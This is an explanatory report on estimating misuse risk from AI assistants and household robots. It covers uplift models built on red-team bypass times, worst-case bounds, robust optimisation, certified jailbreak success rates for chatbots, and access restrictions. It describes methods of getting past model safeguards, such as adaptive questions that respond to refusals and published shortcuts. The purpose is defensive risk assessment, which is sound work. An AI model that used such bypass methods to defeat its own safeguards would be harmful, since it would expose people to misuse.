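The central quantity in the uplift model is effort. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues designed the model for AI assistants that answer questions (*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*). The attacker they model is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

The developer starts by having experts write a set of harmful requests. A red team, a group paid to defeat the safeguards, then tries to get the assistant to fulfil them. The developer records how many requests each tester has succeeded with after a given amount of work. The testers should be more skilled on average than the expected attackers, own no shares in the company, and be free to use any method they find online. The developer runs a separate test to estimate how much time account bans would add to an attack.

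The model then has three steps:

1. Estimate the harm that would occur without the assistant. This takes two curves, one for the chance of success after a given amount of time and one for how much time people are willing to spend.
2. Estimate the harm with the assistant, first as if it had no safeguards and then with the extra time that the red team needed to get past them.
3. Subtract the result of step 1 from the result of step 2. The difference is the uplift, the harm that the assistant adds.

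In each case, the annual harm is

attempts a year × damage per success × average chance of success in the time people will spend

The model treats safeguards as a delay. Suppose someone using an unprotected assistant makes two requests a day and has a 10% chance of success after 30 days. If getting those 60 requests past the safeguards takes another 20 days, the same person reaches 10% only after 50 days. Anyone who would have quit between day 30 and day 50 no longer reaches a 10% chance.

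The paper's formula for step 1 mistakenly uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant, where the definitions require the curve without any assistant. A developer who copied the formula would always find that the assistant adds no risk.

### A shortcut for robots

In a simplified version for a robot, the attacker needs only one harmful instruction to get through. Suppose there are 100 would-be attackers a year and they differ in patience:

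| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Attackers willing to spend it |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50 |
| 10 hours | 10 |
| 100 hours | 1 |

If the safeguards take 100 hours to defeat, one person a year gets through. If someone then publishes a shortcut that takes an hour, 50 people a year get through. In simulated homes, about half of the attempts that got past a guardrail ended in harm, so harmful events would rise from about one every two years to about 25 a year.

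The average time testers need can understate this risk. If nine testers each take 100 hours and the tenth takes one, the average is about 90 hours, which suggests roughly one successful attacker a year. But if the tenth tester's method is easy to write down, the relevant time is one hour. The developer has to ask whether others could copy the fastest method.

Subtracting the harm that would happen anyway also works differently for robots. A former partner in another city needs a machine to injure the victim, but someone standing next to the victim may not. Suppose that 5 of 100 hostile people would injure a resident if there were no robot, and 8 would if there were one, 6 of them by using it. The uplift is 3 injuries, which shows whether the robot makes the public less safe. But the robot's insurer may face claims for all 6 injuries in which it was used.

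Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers should routinely measure uplift by comparing, in studies with people, what users can do with an AI model and with conventional tools. Murray and colleagues instead relied on experts' estimates. For ransomware, the middle estimate from their simulated experts was $103 million in damage a year with the best AI of late 2025 and $196 million with AI at the top of the study's two cybersecurity tests. Neither approach measures how long it takes to get past a robot's safeguards.

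### Responding when the estimate rises

Clymer and colleagues attach three policies to the model. The developer tests the safeguards before release and withholds the assistant if the estimated risk is above a set threshold. Testing continues throughout deployment, and the red team watches social media and black markets for new methods. If the risk is forecast to cross the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

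They call the month arbitrary but check it with a simulation. Simulated novices start their attempts at random times, and at a chosen moment a method appears that defeats all the safeguards. The risk climbs gradually, because they still have to do weeks or months of work after the assistant starts helping them. With the example's inputs, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, which leaves time for a one-month response. The forecast therefore has to cover the risk a month ahead even if the safeguards suddenly stop working.

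A robot's manufacturer would not have that much time, because a harmful instruction can injure someone within minutes. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open question. In the example, 50 successful attackers a year is about one a week. If they arrive at a steady rate, about four would succeed before a one-month response, causing about two harmful events. But if the 49 people who would have spent an hour on an attack last year, but not a hundred hours, all heard about the shortcut and came back in the first week, they would cause about 25 harmful events before a monthly review.

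The model also assumes that a new method doesn't change how many people try, and that time is the only obstacle the assistant affects. Someone attacking a home robot may worry more about getting caught than about spending ten hours. Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false but that developers can choose cautious values to compensate. They also warn that overly cautious estimates could "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

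### What nobody has measured for robots

Adversarial risk analysis requires estimates of what hostile people want from a household robot, what they believe about its defences, how many plan ahead, and how many switch or give up after a repair. Nobody seems to have measured any of these, although a developer could learn about switching by comparing attempts before and after a repair.

The uplift model needs the number of would-be attackers, the time testers take to make a robot cause harm, and the time attackers are willing to spend. Published attack tests report success rates rather than hours, but testers could easily record hours too. The time attackers are willing to spend is harder to measure. Logs could show how many people quit after one, five or thirty refusals, but if someone succeeds on the third try, the logs show only that they were willing to try three times. Logs also miss people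 who were put off before they started and those who practised on a robot they had rented.

Both estimates go out of date quickly. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the uplift model by the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that more people will try to get past safeguards during deployment and that developers must keep revisiting their assumptions. A robot developer should redo the simulation of attackers' choices after every repair or model update, and whenever the logs show attackers moving to a different kind of harm. The estimate of time needs updating as soon as anyone finds a faster method. Between those events, how often to check depends on how much harm could occur before the next check. For a robot that strangers can reach over the internet, that may mean checking for new methods every day.

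## Choosing between a probability, a worst-case bound and restricted access

Forecasts of what attackers will do go out of date whenever someone finds a better method or the manufacturer changes the robot. A regulator may therefore want a figure that holds whatever attackers choose. A worst-case bound provides one, but it can be so high that it rules nothing out. An access restriction changes who can attack in the first place. For the fleet of 1,000 household robots, the options compare like this:

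| Option | Claim | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | The fleet will cause about 219 harmful events a year | A hostile share and a hazard success rate that stay roughly the same | Attackers learn, grow in number or move to a weaker point |
| Worst-case bound | The fleet will cause at most 803 events a year, however skilled the attackers are | A ceiling on hostile instructions and on the harm each one can do | The ceiling is wrong, or too high to be useful |
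| Access restriction | Only certain people can give the robot certain orders | A way to check identity, and enforcement that an attacker can't switch off | Someone steals an account, abuses their own or bypasses the interface |

### A bound for an unknown attacker

An estimator who knows nothing about the attackers' skill has to allow for a hazard success rate of up to 100%. If h is the hostile share, r is the ordinary harm rate and M is the worst harm that one instruction can do, then

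harm per instruction ≤ (1 − h) × r + h × M

When the estimator counts events, M is 1, because at worst every hostile instruction causes one harmful event. In the fleet, ordinary use causes 73 events a year and the 730 hostile instructions cause at most 730 more, so the bound is 803. The estimate of 219 is lower because it uses a 20% chance that a hostile instruction ends in harm.

The worst-case bound does not depend on attack test results. A guardrail that cuts the hazard success rate from 48% to 6% leaves the bound at 803, because a future attacker might get past it every time. The manufacturer can lower the bound only by reducing the number of hostile instructions or the harm that each can do.

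The bound also needs a ceiling on the hostile share, h. At a share of 1 in 1,000, the bound rises to about 7,400 events. With no ceiling, h could be 1, and the bound would be 7.3 million events. A regulator would learn from this only that every instruction could do harm, which is true of any machine strong enough to hurt someone.

Reviewers can support a ceiling on the hostile share by reading logs, but they need more evidence than they would for an estimate. Under the regulator's limit of 500 events a year, the worst-case bound allows at most 427 hostile instructions, or about 1 in 17,100. Reviewers would have to read about 51,000 randomly chosen instructions and find none that was hostile, five times as many as when the estimator relied on the 20% success rate. They would also know only the past share, which could rise sharply, as Hyundai and Kia thefts did after years at an ordinary rate.

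### Limits on force, tools and tries

A physical limit holds no matter how clever the attacker is. The next table shows the fleet's 730 hostile instructions multiplied by the US injury weight for the worst injury the robot could cause.

| Worst injury one instruction can cause | Bound on hostile harm, in death-equivalents a year |
|---|---|
| Death | 730 |
| Serious injury | 77 |
| Moderate injury | 34 |
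| Minor injury | 2.2 |

The earlier estimates of hostile harm in this fleet were 0.9 and 8.7 death-equivalents a year. A bound of 730 deaths in 1,000 homes is useless for any decision. But if the robot can cause only minor injuries, the bound is lower than the higher of the two estimates for an unrestricted robot. (Each row assumes one victim per instruction, though a house fire can have several.)

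Speed is probably the simplest thing to limit. A robot's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so a 30 kg robot carries 15 joules at one metre per second and under 4 at half that speed. Low speed doesn't protect people from a knife or a gas hob, so the designer also has to limit the tools the robot can hold and the rooms it can enter. These limits make the robot less useful. For example, it can't unload the dishwasher if it isn't allowed in the kitchen.

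The limit also has to be one the attacker can't change. An attacker who controls the software can remove a speed limit set there, but can't make a weak motor strong enough to crush a hand.

Limiting hostile users' attempts can bound the risk without any assumption about the hostile share. Suppose each robot locks itself after a harmful event until the manufacturer has investigated and removed any hostile user's access. If no home contains more than one hostile person, hostile use causes at most 1,000 events a year, one per home. A trial in 1,000 comparable homes that finds no hostile person supports a ceiling of 0.3% on the share of homes with one, or three homes in the fleet. The bound is then 3 + 73 = 76 events a year, about a third of the original estimate. This works only if the robot detects the harm, and it may not if someone gets hurt after the robot has left the room.

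### Planning for a set of attack probabilities

A bound that ignores guardrails can't help a developer choose between them. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation for defenders who face attackers with better information. The defender lists all the attack probabilities that fit what she knows, which they call the uncertainty set, and picks the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss across that set. In their example of two targets, the chance that the attacker chooses the less promising one is 0%, 30% or 40%, depending on how much he can find out beforehand.

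Suppose the fleet faces 730 hostile attempts, each meant either to start a fire or to poison someone. Fire attempts succeed 60% of the time and poisoning attempts 50%. These attackers don't switch aims. The developer's best guess is that 70% of attempts aim at fire, but she considers anything from 20% to 80% plausible. Her budget lets her either close one route completely or halve both success rates.

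| Repair | Harmful events if 20% aim at fire | If 70% do | If 80% do | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the fire route | 292 | 110 | 73 | 292 |
| Close the poisoning route | 88 | 307 | 350 | 350 |
| Halve both success rates | 190 | 208 | 212 | 212 |

Closing the fire route is the better option under her best guess. Robust optimisation favours halving both rates, because the worst case is then 212 events instead of 292. If her best guess is right, halving both rates would lead to 98 more events a year than closing the fire route. If she could show that at least 42% of attempts aim at fire, closing the fire route would also be best in the worst case. Evidence about the low end of her range could therefore change the decision, but learning whether the top is 75% or 80% could not. Brown and Cox point out that information has no value if it cannot change a decision.

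The ranking of the repairs doesn't depend on the figure of 730 attempts, as long as the number is the same whichever repair she chooses. This is useful because the number of attempts is the input with the least evidence behind it.

If the set contains only one possibility, the method gives the same answer as ordinary expected value. If it contains everything imaginable, the developer ends up planning for the worst attacker. The method also does not protect against anything she left out of the set, such as a third kind of harm nobody thought of.

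### Measuring possibility instead of probability

Eisenberg and Alderson (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems*, propose replacing probabilities with possibilities when the threat is an adversary. The analyst scores how likely each scenario is, then divides each score by the largest score, instead of by the total as she would to get probabilities. The most plausible scenario therefore has a possibility of 1, and the values don't have to add up to one, so "no attack" can have a possibility of 1 while an attack has 0.75. Adding possibilities makes no sense, so the analyst takes the largest value instead.

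Eisenberg and Alderson combine the two ways of treating likelihood with two ways of treating consequences, by their size or by whether they cross a threshold, which gives four measures. In their example, a small power grid can suffer four kinds of blackout, and its engineers can eliminate only one. Losses are in megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity that customers don't receive, and the threshold is 20 MWh.

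| Blackout eliminated | Expected loss | Probability of crossing the threshold | Largest loss | Highest possibility of crossing the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 9.1% | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 15 MWh, 7% probability | **3.0** | 9.1% | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 MWh, 0.1% probability | 3.1 | 9.0% | **25** | 0.5 |
| 20 MWh, 5% probability | 3.1 | **4.1%** | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 25 MWh, 4% probability | 3.1 | 5.1% | 1,000 | **0.25** |

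A different repair is best on each measure. The choice by expected loss is fragile because it depends on a difference of 0.05 MWh. If the smallest blackout had a probability of 6.6% instead of 7%, eliminating it would become the worst of the four repairs on that measure. The largest loss is a crude measure because three of the four repairs leave it unchanged.

A worst case also needs limits, or some extreme scenario will always determine it. One limit is a plausibility filter, which drops every scenario with a possibility below a cutoff. Another is an attack budget, the number of components that an attacker can disable at once. Eisenberg and Alderson warn that a slight change in the budget can completely change which components appear critical. In another version of the grid example, they apply the same cutoff, 0.001, to probabilities and to possibilities. The rare 1,000 MWh blackout then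 drops out of the expected loss but stays in the worst case. The cutoff alone lowers the expected loss from 3.5 to 2.5 MWh.

For a household robot, the attack budget could be the number of safeguards that fail at the same time. One failure might cause a scald at worst, while two might allow a fire. To filter scenarios, an expert judges only whether each one is plausible enough to plan for, which is easier than estimating how often it will happen. Eisenberg and Alderson argue that possibilities suit events with no data, for which a probability would be spurious. However, the decision then depends heavily on which scenarios the expert considers plausible enough. Eisenberg and Alderson describe their framework as a start and probably not the final approach.

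### What a certified attack rate covers

A statistical guarantee attached to attack tests is a probability that holds for one way of testing, though it can look like a worst-case bound. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, certify chatbots with a framework called C3LLM. They took 68 harmful aims involving cybercrime or chemical and biological weapons and built a set of 100 related questions for each. They then used sampling rules to draw random conversations from each set, running 50 per rule and aim. GPT-4o judged whether any answer was catastrophic, and the researchers calculated a 95% confidence interval for the probability of a catastrophic answer.

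They didn't ask the simpler question of whether a model can ever give a catastrophic answer, because with so many possible conversations the answer is yes for any language model. That question therefore can't be used to compare models. The worst-case bound for a robot has the same defect if there is no ceiling on the share of hostile users.

The certified interval depends on the rule that draws the conversations. These are the median intervals for cybercrime under three of the four rules:

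| Model | Questions drawn independently, some with added attack text | Chains of related questions | Questions that respond to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 12–37% | 20–47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9–31% | 23–51% | 32–61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37–66% | 26–55% | 39–68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 47–75% | 54–81% |

Certifying gpt-oss-120b with independent questions gives a risk of at most 31%, while the rule that responds to refusals gives a risk of at least 32%. The models are from 2024 and 2025, so these percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but a newer model's certificate would also depend on the test used.

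A more sophisticated attacker isn't always more successful. A plain-language account of the work, *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, describes independent questions as the lowest level of attacker capability and adaptive ones as the highest. But DeepSeek-R1 did worst with independent questions, perhaps because some of them included the added attack text. Testing only the most sophisticated attacker could therefore miss the most effective one.

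Even the adaptive rule is a fixed procedure that the researchers wrote in advance, and a real attacker can do something else. With only 50 conversations, the upper limit is still 7% even if none produces a catastrophic answer.

Other work on certification states the same condition. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) allows attacks in the certified distribution, as long as the distribution doesn't change. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) adds that a certificate can become invalid if the mix of attacks or users changes, or if a new model judges the answers, and that its own guarantee doesn't cover adaptive adversaries.

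*Available Guardrails* (2026) illustrates how much a change in users can affect systems that answer only when they are confident enough. When the share of requests outside the system's scope rose to 30%, precision fell to 75%. Correcting exactly for the new mix restored precision to 94%, but the system then answered only 46% of requests. The problem was worse when the requests looked the same but their correct answers had changed. Monitoring detected only 11.3% of small shifts of this kind within 2,000 checks.

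A robot's hazard success rate from a trial with adult volunteers doesn't apply to homes with teenagers, or to the same homes after an update lets people give the robot orders by phone.

### Restricting who can give orders

An access restriction changes one or more terms of the hostile-use formula: hostile people, tries per person, hazard success rate and severity.

| Restriction | Example for a home robot | Term it changes |
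|---|---|---|
| Vetted users | Only people who pass a check get an account | Hostile people |
| Roles | Guests can ask for a glass of water, but only the owner can ask for anything involving the hob | Hazard success rate and severity for each kind of user |
| Task list | The robot never handles blades or boiling liquids | Severity, including the worst harm possible |
| Rate limit | The robot pauses after several refused orders | Tries per person |
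| Ban | The manufacturer closes the account of anyone who tries to misuse the robot | Tries per person, once someone has noticed |
| Supervised operation | A person approves risky steps before the robot takes them | Hazard success rate, and the harm rate in ordinary use |

Rate limits and bans help most against persistent people. Suppose the fleet's 730 hostile attempts come from about 24 people who try 30 times each, and each try has an independent 20% chance of success. If the robot shuts a person out after three refusals, that person causes an average of 0.75 harmful events instead of 6, and the fleet's hostile events fall from 146 to about 18. The rule would prevent none of these events if 730 different people tried once each.

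Roles and task lists also reduce harm from careless use. For example, a robot that takes orders involving boiling milk only from adults will refuse a seven-year-old who innocently asks for hot chocolate.

The remote supervision that 1X offers for chores Neo hasn't learned probably does little to prevent hostile use, because someone who wants to cause harm can choose a chore the robot already does well. A company can easily ban a user by ending a subscription, but it can expect a dispute if it disables a robot that someone has bought outright. There seem to be no published figures on how often such restrictions prevent misuse of home robots.

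Developers of AI models have more experience with restricted access. In September 2026, OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities of its model GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. A robot manufacturer could similarly offer ordinary chores to everyone and risky skills only to people who need them. But a company that serves a model online can require an account for every request, while a robot in a living room hears anyone in the room. Unless the robot reliably recognises voices or faces, a guest can use the owner's privileges by speaking to it.

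### What restrictions cost

Vetting can turn away many lawful users for each hostile one. Suppose 10,000 people apply to buy a robot and one in 500 is hostile. A check that catches 80% of hostile applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the others would turn away 16 hostile applicants and 499 lawful ones, or about 31 lawful applicants for each hostile one. The check also covers only the buyer, but someone else may misuse the robot, possibly against the buyer.

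Lockouts have a similar drawback. At Llama Guard's rate of about one wrong refusal every two days, a rule that locks the robot after three refusals would shut out the family every five or six days. Counting only refusals within the same hour would help, though a patient attacker could then space out the attempts.

Restrictions may be most burdensome for the people who need the robot most. A rule against serving hot drinks is a small nuisance for someone who can make their own tea, but it can defeat the purpose of the robot for someone who can't lift a kettle.

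Restrictions also leave some attackers in place:

- **Stolen accounts.** If thieves take over 1% of the fleet's accounts in a year, ten homes are exposed to a hostile person. If one home in 500 has a hostile resident, only two are exposed that way, so vetting residents would address the smaller problem.
- **Insiders.** A remote supervisor may be able to reach hundreds of homes. Supervision reduces the chance of harm from any one order but creates a person who could misuse many robots.
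- **Intruders.** Someone who breaks into the robot's software doesn't have to log in or ask the language model for anything. Roles and rate limits in the app don't affect them, but a weak motor does.

### The dispute over attack probabilities

Some analysts defend expected value as a guide to spending. A developer with a limited budget has to compare a better guardrail with a softer gripper, and a worst-case bound is no help if it assumes the guardrail fails. Expected value also suits an insurer, which can cover losses in one home with premiums from others. RAND argued for risk estimates on similar practical grounds.

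The argument for a worst-case bound is strongest when harm is irreversible. A company can replace broken plates and learn from the mistake, but it can't compensate a person who has died, and the victim didn't share in the savings from leaving out a safeguard. But a kitchen knife or a car can also kill, and people accept both. A worst-case rule therefore needs a plausibility filter or a budget, and choosing one requires the kind of judgement about attackers that the rule was meant to avoid.

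Many security engineers reject attack probabilities. In *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*, Braband (2017) argues that such probabilities don't apply because targeted attacks aren't random and the threat can change as soon as someone discovers a new flaw. He adds that safety authorities have trouble approving a system on the basis of subjective probabilities. He also criticises a draft standard, rejected in a vote, that multiplied scores from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact and divided the result by a "tolerable" risk of 4. The scores only rank categories, so multiplying them is meaningless.

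His alternative is to grade the attacker. IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems, defines four security levels. Level 1 protects against casual or unintended violations, and level 4 against attackers with extended resources, specialist skills and high motivation. Under a German railway standard, the assessor scores an attacker's resources and know-how from 2 to 4, looks up the level in a grid, and subtracts one level if the attacker would need access to the site, if investigators could trace the attack, or if the attack could do only limited harm.

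For home robots, this scheme sets the level too low for the attacker who may matter most, a former partner with access to the app. He has few resources and ordinary skills, which gives level 2. Police could probably trace the commands to his account, so the level drops to 1, which covers only casual or unintended violations. But someone who wants to hurt a particular person may not care about getting caught. The scheme does better with a stranger who attacks over the internet, has medium resources, knows the system and leaves no trace, which calls for level 3.

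Braband acknowledges that critics may find this approach too focused on the attacker's capability, so he adds a check with a conventional risk matrix, which brings likelihood back into the assessment. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* argues that levels based on attackers make cybersecurity risks difficult to compare with a company's other risks, and reports that many corporations grade the consequences instead.

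The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, agrees with the security engineers. According to Censinet, FDA's non-binding guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (February 2026) states that it is "not possible to assess and quantify the likelihood of an incident" from historical data or modelling. MedCrypt's *Happy Final FDA Cybersecurity Premarket Guidance Day to Those Who Celebrate* quotes the same passage from an earlier edition, which tells manufacturers to assess exploitability, meaning how easily someone could use a flaw. MedCrypt says manufacturers can no longer rely on the excuse that nobody would want to hack the device, or that an attacker would have to be within 60 feet. The second excuse would be especially weak for a home robot, whose most likely attacker may be in the same room.

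Machinery standards are moving in this direction too. A technical specification from BSI, the British standards body, covers the parts of IEC 62443 relevant to machine safety control systems.

No single position is enough for a home robot. Grading attackers works for strangers who attack over a network, because their skill and resources determine whether they succeed. Expected value works for accidents and for nuisances whose recorded rate is stable, such as vandalism. Neither gives much protection against a determined person at home, and the best defence against such a person is a robot that cannot do serious harm.

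### A procedure for choosing

1. List the harms that nobody could undo, such as a death or a permanent injury, and check whether the robot could physically cause them.
2. Remove any dangerous ability that the robot doesn't need for its job.
3. Set a ceiling on hostile instructions or hostile people, record the evidence for it, and calculate the worst-case bound. If the bound is below the acceptable limit, use it.
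4. If the bound is too high, ask whether attackers could still learn something that would raise their success rate. If they couldn't, and no irreversible harm is possible, use a probability with its range.
5. If attackers could learn but all the harm is reversible, choose defences by robust optimisation and check that the total would stay within the limit if attacks rose tenfold.
6. If attackers could learn and irreversible harm is possible, restrict users, tasks or tries until the bound meets the limit. Count stolen accounts and insiders as hostile.
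7. If no restriction brings the bound below the limit, don't release the robot for that use.

The fleet fails at step 3 because its bound is 803 events and the regulator allows 500. Its attackers can learn, and a robot that can carry a knife can kill, so the manufacturer has to go to step 6. At that step, the lock after a harmful event and the evidence about hostile homes lower the bound to 76 events. Up to three of those could still be killings, so a regulator who won't accept three killings a year in 1,000 homes should also require that the robot can't pick up a blade or turn on the gas.

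### Wording the claim

A claim such as "the robot resists 94% of attacks" leaves out the attackers, the software version and the date. A better one for the fleet would read like this:

> Robots of model M with software version 4.2, in up to 1,000 private homes, will cause an average of no more than 76 harmful events a year, of which no more than three will come from hostile use. The claim assumes that only registered adults can give orders, that nobody can control the robot from outside the home, and that the robot cannot pick up blades, carry boiling liquids or turn on a hob. It also assumes that the robot locks after any harmful event until the manufacturer has investigated, that ordinary use causes no more than 10 harmful events per million instructions, and that at most three homes contain someone who wants to misuse the robot. A one-year trial in 1,000 comparable homes found no such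 person, which supports the limit of three homes with 95% confidence. The claim expires after six months, or sooner if the software changes. The manufacturer will withdraw it at once if hostile instructions appear in a fourth home, if the fleet causes 13 or more harmful events in a month, if anyone publishes a way around the lock or the task limits, or if someone gains control of a robot from outside the home.

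The trigger is 13 because the fleet should average about six ordinary harm events a month, and 13 or more would occur by chance only about once in eight years. A lower trigger would catch problems earlier but cause more false alarms. The trigger for published methods matters because attackers could use a new method in many homes before the monthly count rises.

An expiry date alone would leave up to six months in which nobody checks the claim. Singh (2026) found in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that a one-time certificate can't limit harm after inspection ends, but that continued monitoring with the power to withdraw approval can, although it reduces the number of tasks completed.

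Withdrawing the claim protects people only if the robots also change what they do. The manufacturer should decide in advance which tasks the robots will be limited to, such as folding laundry and carrying light objects, and test that it can switch the whole fleet to them within a day.
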